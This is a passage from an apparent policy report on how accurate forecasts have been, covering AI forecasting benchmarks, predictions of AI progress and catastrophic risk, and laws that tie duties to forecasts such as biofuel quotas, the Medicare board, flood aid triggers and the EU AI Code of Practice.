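ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, avoids these leaks by using only questions about events that have not yet happened. In its first round, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 on a set of 200 questions, compared with 0.122 for the best AI model and 0.121 for the median forecast of the general public.

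By October 2025 the best AI model forecast more accurately than the public but less accurately than superforecasters, scoring 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. These questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas the benchmark's other questions are about data series such as share prices, where machines have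 an advantage. In April, superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the benchmark's index, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. The company has a commercial interest, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

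*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions at the same time. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
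| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so one team could still be moderately better than the other. But the bots have clearly closed most of the 2025 gap.

Individual professionals kept an edge over the bots, taking the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Which bots are on a team also matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August in the separate summer Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting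 company, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

AI forecasts are cheap enough for an agency to request one for every important assumption in an impact assessment. Many of those assumptions, such as fuel prices and the number of factories that will close, resemble the data questions on which AI systems do best. But nearly all the scored questions resolved within weeks or months, as in the human tournaments.

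### Structured forecasts in government

Government bodies have used some of these methods, mostly Cooke's, for decades. The European Union and the American nuclear regulator used it to study nuclear safety in the 1990s. Officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied on it during a long volcanic eruption. Colson and Cooke list EPA, the US Department of Homeland Security, the European Commission and the British government among the bodies that have commissioned studies since 2006.

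In one such study, which was close to an ordinary forecast of environmental harm, experts estimated how likely two invasive species of carp were to establish themselves in Lake Erie and what the consequences would be. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports that performance weights did somewhat worse on new questions than on those used to set them, but better than equal weights.

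According to Cooke and colleagues, the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted numerical probabilities in 1976 but dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them.

A more basic problem is that many forecasts don't address the decision a government has to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that officials who know an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still know little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome with and without a given policy.

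An impact assessment needs one forecast of what will happen if an agency adopts a rule and another of what will happen if it doesn't, but such conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose a safety agency adopts rules mainly when injuries are rising. Forecasters may then correctly expect more injuries if the agency adopts a rule than if it doesn't, even though the rule prevents some. Also, only one of the two forecasts can be checked against what happens, because the agency either adopts the rule or doesn't.

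### Testing structured forecasts against impact assessments

None of these tournaments, expert panels or AI benchmarks compared its forecasts with an agency's impact assessment of the same rule. The idea that structured forecasting would improve such assessments is therefore inferred from results on other kinds of questions.

Researchers could test structured forecasting directly by taking a random sample of proposed rules and asking several groups to forecast the quantities in each assessment: the number of firms covered, the cost per firm, the total cost and the reduction in harm. The groups could include trained generalists, experts weighted by Cooke's method, and AI systems. These groups and the agency's own analysts would all give ranges with stated probabilities. Only some forecasters should see the agency's estimate, because those who see it could score well by copying it.

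Before the rule took effect, the researchers would also commit to the data sources and the method for estimating the baseline, preferably with a comparison group of unregulated firms. A separate team that had not seen the forecasts would later estimate what happened. The researchers could then measure the accuracy, bias and calibration of each group's forecasts.

If structured forecasts were closer to the outcome than the agency's for 65 percent of rules, a test would need about 85 rules to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. OMB's 2005 count of the largest rules implies only about eight a year. If the test used only those rules, just collecting enough of them would take more than a decade.

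Researchers could get results sooner by checking the assumptions that most often went wrong in past assessments. Within a year or two, they could see how many firms a privacy law covers, whether factories have bought the expected equipment, and what a compliance credit costs. They could not save time by having AI systems forecast the effects of old rules, because the results may already be in the systems' training data.

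## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests. Their record on dangerous capabilities is mixed, and almost none of their forecasts of serious harm can be scored yet. Accurate forecasts of one of these are weak evidence that forecasts of the next will be accurate, because a model may do well on a written biology test and still be no help to a beginner in a laboratory. Even if it does help, harm occurs only if someone misuses that help or has an accident.

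### The 2022 tournament

The first large set of AI forecasts to come due is from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. The 169 participants answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century.

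By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four of these were about AI performance, and three of those used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
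| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters did so by more. But the four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because they all resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models.

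Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

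Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. Legislators who commission forecasts should also ask for a projection of the current trend.

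### Benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts made around the end of 2024 were much more accurate. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best benchmark scores of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
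| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some underestimated Cybench because they thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

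These volunteers came mainly from social media and a newsletter, and they were unusually confident in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. But the half with the shorter timelines answered the 2025 questions no more accurately than the rest.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more carefully chosen panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who make new forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Events have already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts.

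In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The model solved five of them, while the forecast for 2026 implied about two.

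The next example uses firmer measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest software task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the panel began forecasting the end-of-year record. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). About 84 percent of the increase that experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

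The panel's most striking miss may be in mathematics. In August and September 2025, experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians had checked it by the next day.

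One surprise doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. Some forecasts were low because of the prize's rules, not the mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) notes that the rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and that many sceptics thought this ruled out an award by 2027. They may still be right if the question depends on the award. Others wrongly argued that current AI could not do such creative work at all.

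Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Early in 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. Experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July, the leading systems had probably matched the superforecasters' score, though Good Judgment disputes this.

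These examples exaggerate the lag because a question about 2030 can be answered in 2026 only if progress is faster than expected. Questions on which forecasters were too optimistic stay open until the deadline. AI Digest's survey avoids this problem because all its benchmark questions closed on the same date, and it found a smaller lag. Forecasters probably still underestimate benchmark progress on average, but by less than they did in 2022.

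Forecasts of more distant milestones are less stable and depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart. Rewording the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Forecasting results are also easy to misreport. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its description of a question about how other panellists would later judge AI progress. Expecting 25 percent of panellists to choose "rapid progress" is not the same as giving rapid progress a 25 percent chance.

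### Dangerous capabilities

Forecasts of when AI would develop dangerous capabilities were too late when measured against one developer's own risk ratings, but much too early when measured against the results of a laboratory experiment.

In its survey, AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65 percent for a similar rise for autonomous action, and 30 percent for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

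Epoch AI thinks the forecasters were wrong about weapons mainly because they doubted that models could give real help to people with only basic training. But OpenAI's rating of its own product determined the outcome, so forecasters had to predict the company's judgment as well as the technology. A fourth question had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category it covered.

A 2025 randomised trial gives a more direct measure. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use that summer's AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

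| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. Virologists were off by a factor of almost eight and superforecasters by a factor of three. Most of the virologists' error came from greatly overestimating what novices could do without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

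The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, which is too few to show that AI is useless to novices. The true success rate with AI could be as high as 13 percent, though that would still be below every forecast in the AI column. The differences between groups of forecasters were also not statistically significant, so the trial is only modest evidence that superforecasters understand such questions better than virologists do.

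Written tests had suggested much faster progress. An earlier survey asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk if models matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. By 2025 leading models far outperformed expert virologists on that test, sooner than most of the forecasters had expected. Yet in the trial, access to AI did not measurably help novices do the physical work. A legislature would therefore have concluded that the danger had arrived if it set a capability threshold by the written test, but not if it used the trial.

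### From capability to harm

In the same survey, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent when the experts assumed that models had gained several capabilities, including the one measured by the virology test.

That conditional forecast implied that later forecasts would rise once models passed the test. But when Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was still 0.3 percent. The comparison is imperfect because their panel had a larger share of superforecasters, their definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and passing the virology test met only part of the earlier condition. Still, it suggests that people may not change their forecasts after an event in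 the way they said they would.

After seeing the trial's results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that AI increased novices' success rate from 5 to 25 percent. In their view, a fivefold gain in novices' success rate would roughly double the risk. This is plausible, since an attacker also needs materials, time and a motive, but no one can check it against outcomes.

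The forecasts that come closest to scored predictions of AI's effects on the world are about revenue and public opinion. AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion, but applying their expected growth to the correct baseline still gives only about $22 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Neither error is much evidence of how well they can predict disasters.

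### Eighteen catastrophes at 10 percent

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher estimates of harm. The estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In this study, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030.

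The experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no additional precautions. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, it stayed above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24. The table shows the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | No added precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
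|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

"Catastrophe" covers very different events here. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses, a global collapse of democracy or a "total surveillance state". American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, which would put a million deaths at $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. The researchers first set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. An expert who added up losses over the whole five years would need to expect an average of only $20 billion a year to reach $100 billion.

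The 18 estimates have surprising implications when combined. If each catastrophe had exactly a 10 percent chance and all were independent, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85 percent

With the higher figures for the five risks in the table, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be at least 91 percent. It would be much lower if the catastrophes always occurred together. In that case, if every risk were at 10 percent, the probability of at least one would also be 10 percent. With the table's figures, it can't be below 21.5 percent, which is the probability for dangerous capabilities alone.

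Adding up the probabilities gives an expected total of at least 2.2 risks reaching the catastrophic level by 2030, whether or not the risks are independent. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5 percent, then whenever one happened, an average of about ten of the 18 risks would have to reach that level together. Some of this could be double counting, since Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-assisted bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

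None of this proves that any expert was inconsistent, because different people rated different risks, with between 34 and 163 experts for each. Nobody estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, though the researchers could easily have asked for it. They warn against inferring that chance from their results and say that the catastrophes are probably correlated. But a government can't plan sensibly if the same study is compatible with both a 22 percent chance of catastrophe and near certainty.

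The individual figures may also be too high. They are averages, so a minority can raise them substantially. If four fifths of a group say 2 percent and the rest say 42 percent, the average is 10 percent. The answer format may also have raised them, since an unsure expert who spread the points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20 percent. Saeri and colleagues add that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that participants rated only their own specialities, where their concern may be greatest.

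The tournament's forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 were far lower, at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but its threshold was about 800 million deaths, so both sets of numbers can be right. The Delphi forecasts will be hard to score even in 2030, because people will disagree about whether false information has caused a "global breakdown of truth and trust", and because the higher estimates apply only if nobody takes additional precautions.

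### Why debate did not settle the disagreement

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion in teams, some of which included both groups, did little to narrow the gap between their estimates.

A later project tried harder to resolve disagreement about AI risk, with 22 participants chosen for their opposing views. The worried participants, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group changed its forecast much. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

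The gap was hard to close because a sceptic would need very strong evidence to move from 0.12 percent to 20 percent. Those probabilities are odds of about 1 to 830 and 1 to 4, so the evidence would have to be about 200 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. A higher benchmark score is far weaker evidence than that, because people would also see rapid progress if AI turned out to be very useful and safe.

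The two sides also reason differently. Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened, and humanity has never gone extinct. People who study AI risk are more likely to start with a mechanism, such as a highly capable system pursuing the wrong goal, and ask what would stop it. Neither approach is obviously wrong, and few events before 2030 would discredit either. The gap is probably wider because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger.

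Disagreement about the speed of progress now explains less than it did. By spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than its experts. Their median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. A person can expect rapid progress but slow effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, and gives the example of driverless cars, which face new regulations in city after city.

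Near-term accuracy helps little in choosing between the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The experts' better results on AI progress deserve some weight. On a typical one of the four AI questions, they gave the actual outcome about 2.8 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of how fast AI improves by roughly 3 to 1. That is far short of 200 to 1, and it concerns progress rather than harm. The laboratory trial, which is closer to the question of harm, favoured the superforecasters.

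A regulator who needs to estimate the risk of a rare disaster therefore has no good reason yet to discard either group's forecast. Combining the forecasts is also awkward, because the result depends heavily on the formula. The ordinary average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, more than six times their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 1.5 percent. An agency that publishes a combined figure should publish the two original forecasts beside it.

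## Laws that already tie duties to a forecast

A forecast trigger is a legal rule that imposes a duty when a forecast crosses a set value. Such rules are uncommon, but governments and aid agencies have tried a few. Since 2010, American fuel suppliers' yearly quota for one type of biofuel has depended on a government forecast, and the early forecasts assumed millions of gallons when hardly anyone was making the fuel. A Medicare board would have had to propose spending cuts if a forecast rose above a target, but Congress abolished the board before that happened. Aid agencies release money before floods based on forecasts that they can test against decades of past weather. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires forecasts of dangerous capabilities but attaches no fixed duty to them, and nobody has to check their accuracy.

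### Biofuel quotas

The 2007 renewable fuel law set yearly volumes for cellulosic biofuel but allowed for production falling short. By 30 November each year, EPA must project how much the industry will make in the following year, starting from an estimate by the Energy Information Administration (EIA). If EPA's projection is below the volume in the law, the projection becomes the quota. Suppliers who can't find enough fuel can buy waiver credits from EPA instead.

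The table gives the figures for the first four years, in millions of gallons.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume in the 2007 law* | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| EIA estimate | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| EPA projection | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| Actual production | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.8* |

(Figures with an asterisk are in ethanol-equivalent gallons, which adjust for energy content. On that scale, EPA's 2013 projection was 6 million.)

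Most of the figures up to 2012 come from Judge Williams's opinion in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). The industry made about 22,000 gallons in 2012, according to *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013), so EPA's projection was almost 400 times that amount. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015) reports that suppliers largely met the quotas for 2010 to 2012 by buying waiver credits in place of fuel that did not exist.

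The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, sued over the 2012 quota. EPA had written that it wanted to balance uncertainty about production with "the objective of promoting growth in the industry". The agency worried that a low figure would depress the market for the fuel.

In January 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that EPA's method was unlawful because it "did not take neutral aim at accuracy." Judge Williams reasoned that a "projected volume" is a prediction of what will happen, and that EPA may not deliberately favor overestimates over underestimates. The court required EPA to aim for an unbiased forecast, even if the forecast later proved wrong.

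The court rejected two of the industry's other complaints. It held that EPA could depart from EIA's estimate, because a projection can be "based on" an estimate without matching it. EPA could also use the biofuel companies' production plans, which were obviously optimistic, as long as it treated them with caution.

EPA had won earlier cases over standards that relied on technology not yet developed. Williams distinguished those cases because the firms that had to meet the standards had been able to develop the technology themselves. In this case, he wrote, EPA would fine oil refiners if biofuel companies failed, even though refiners had little influence over whether those companies succeeded.

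The biofuel industry argued that the lawsuit came too late because EPA had used the same method a year earlier. Williams answered that a forecasting method can look more arbitrary the longer an agency uses it, because each failure is new evidence against it. A forecast's track record therefore matters legally, and an agency has more to justify when it keeps a method that has failed than when it first tries one.

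However, EPA's wish to promote the industry explains only a small part of its error. Its 2012 projection was about 1.8 million gallons above EIA's but 8.6 million above actual production. EIA did not have that aim, yet its estimate was about 300 times too high. Both agencies relied on the companies' plans for new plants. Repeating the previous year's production would have been more accurate than both agencies' forecasts in 2011, 2012 and 2013, much as simple rules matched or beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

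That simple rule would have had a drawback too, because a quota of zero gives investors no reason to build a plant, so the forecast can help cause the shortage it predicts. EPA was right that its number affected the market, but Congress had told it to predict production at this step, and the rest of the law already promoted the fuel.

### Corrections after the year had ended

The court cancelled the 2012 quota, and according to EPA's *Renewable Fuel Annual Standards*, the agency also proposed cutting the 2011 quota to zero. EPA did not publish its projection for 2013 until August of that year. The American Petroleum Institute complained in *Phantom Fuels Rise Again* (2013) that producers had made only 73,000 gallons so far that year. New information about production then led EPA to reopen the quota. By then the year was over, so the agency based its revised projection on the amount producers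 had actually made, according to its *2013 Cellulosic Biofuel Standard*.

EPA proposed a 2014 quota of 17 million gallons, then replaced it in May 2015 with a proposal for 33 million, according to a later version of the Congressional Research Service report. AFPM, a trade group for refiners, points out that the quotas for 2013 to 2015 appear accurate only because EPA set them so late. Anyone scoring EPA's forecasts would have to exclude those years or score the original proposals.

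Quotas issued late are fairer to suppliers than quotas for nonexistent fuel, but they come too late to guide how much suppliers buy. In 2014 EPA also began counting fuel made from landfill gas as cellulosic, so later production figures do not show whether the technology Congress had in mind, which makes fuel from grass and farm waste, caught up.

### The Medicare board that never met

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Every year from 2013, Medicare's chief actuary had to project the five-year average growth in spending per person and compare it with a target. The target was initially the average of general and medical inflation, and from 2018 it was the growth of GDP per person plus one percentage point.

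If projected growth exceeded the target, the 15-member board had to propose savings. The health secretary would then carry out the proposal unless Congress passed a different plan that saved as much. The savings had to equal the excess, up to 0.5 percent of Medicare spending in the first year and 1.5 percent in later years. This cap limited the cuts that could result from a badly mistaken forecast.

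The law protected the forecast in two ways. The chief actuary works to professional standards of independence, and the government can remove the actuary only for cause. Congress also required the actuary to assume that doctors' fees would stay level. Existing law scheduled large cuts in those fees, but Congress cancelled them year after year, so including them would have distorted the forecast.

In the first determination, in April 2013, the actuary projected growth of 1.15 percent a year against a target of 3.03 percent. Spending per person did grow slowly in those years, so the actuary was right that the board was not needed. The forecasts were less reliable when growth approached the target. In 2016 Medicare's trustees expected the projection to exceed the target in 2017. It did not, and the trustees moved the expected date to 2021.

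The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, predicted in 2010 that the board would save $15.5 billion by 2019, but it saved nothing. In 2012, CBO's central forecast was that spending growth would stay below the target for the next decade, yet it estimated that abolishing the board would cost $3.1 billion. The two were consistent because growth might have been higher than CBO expected, in which case the board would have saved money.

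The law did not account for that chance. The chief actuary compared a single projection with a single target, so if the central projection was below the target, a 5 percent chance of exceeding the target had the same legal effect as a 45 percent chance. That may be acceptable for a budget, since the actuary would check again a year later, but it is a poor way to control a risk whose main danger lies in an unlikely outcome.

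The board failed mostly for political reasons. Members of both parties objected to giving an appointed panel so much power over Medicare, and no president ever nominated anyone to it. Courts played little part. The law barred challenges to how the secretary carried out the savings, and in 2014 a federal appeals court dismissed a constitutional challenge as premature because the board might never act. Congress abolished the board in February 2018.

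### Aid that arrives before the flood

Humanitarian agencies usually raise money after a disaster. In forecast-based aid, donors and agencies agree in advance on a plan, a budget and the forecast that will trigger the funding. Most of these arrangements are standing agreements rather than laws, but they tie action to a forecast in the same way.

The agency has to decide how certain a forecast must be. If C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that early action would prevent in a flood, acting is worthwhile when the probability p satisfies

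p × L > C

If handing out supplies costs $1 million and would prevent $4 million of losses, the agency should act when the chance of a flood is above 25 percent. With perfectly calibrated forecasts, an agency using that trigger could act when no flood comes up to three times out of four and still save money on average. Donors who cannot accept that many false alarms can set a higher trigger, but they will then miss more floods.

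Agencies can test a trigger by applying it to old forecasts. Suppose that a river flooded in eight of 40 years, and the trigger would have released money in ten of the 40, including six of the flood years. It would have caught six of the eight flood years, a hit rate of 75 percent. Four of the ten payments, or 40 percent, would have been false alarms. But those four false alarms would have occurred in only 12.5 percent of the 32 years without a flood. People call both the 40 percent and the 12.5 percent figures the "false-alarm rate", so a legal rule would have to specify which one applies.

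In *Are Kenya Meteorological Department heavy rainfall advisories useful* (2021), MacLeod, Kilavi and colleagues tested 33 heavy-rain warnings from Kenya's weather service. An agency that responded to each warning with measures lasting two weeks would have missed nearly all the floods in 2015 and 2016, but in 2019 it would have anticipated more than 70 percent of those recorded at county level. Because heavy rain is common, the researchers could detect this improvement within five years.

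In 2020, Bangladesh used a two-stage flood trigger. The first stage required a forecast, about ten days ahead, of a more than 50 percent chance of a flood of a size seen about once in five years. Agencies used that warning to prepare. The second stage required a five-day forecast that the river would rise well above its danger level. Forecasts met both conditions in July, the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million, and the flood came as predicted.

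The payments also seem to have helped. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) report in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* that households given about $53 before the flood peaked were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating. One successful payment is weak evidence of the trigger's long-run accuracy, since a flood of that size comes only about twice a decade on a given river.

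Malawi's drought insurance shows how a trigger can miss a disaster. Payment depended on a computer model's estimate of current drought damage rather than a forecast, but the design problem is the same. In 2016 the model estimated that drought had affected about 21,000 people, too few for a payment, while the government counted more than 6 million in need of food. The insurer, African Risk Capacity, found that the model assumed the wrong type of maize. It corrected the model and paid about $8 million, but the money arrived months late. The error was discovered only because the government had made its own count.

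### Timeline estimates in the EU Code of Practice

Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The code had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, by the time the EU's AI Office set up a group for them, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

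In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask each developer to define "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. At least one tier must be beyond the model's present level. The developer must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier.

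The developer must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. The developer must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a template with blanks for the dates by which the developer thinks its models have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of reaching a new tier. If a company filled in March 2027, December 2027 and June 2029, researchers could later check whether its models reached new tiers between the first and last dates of such forecasts about 80 percent of the time. A company that wrote only "between one and three years" would also satisfy the code, but researchers couldn't score its calibration without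 probabilities.

No duty begins when the estimate reaches a particular value. The closest thing to such a trigger is a separate rule that if a developer can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures to keep them acceptable before it proceeds. The code doesn't define "soon" by a probability or a number of months. A developer therefore has some reason to estimate a late date, since an early one could oblige it to act sooner.

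The chapter (Samwald et al.) doesn't require anyone to check how accurate the timeline estimates were. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, but the review covers only whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. Developers must also account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set safety margins. A company that had repeatedly reached new tiers earlier than expected would have to consider that record, though the code does not specify how much the record should change the margins.

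The AI Office could score the estimates itself by comparing them with later events, because it receives each framework unredacted, along with a log of changes. The public may not be able to, because developers need to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

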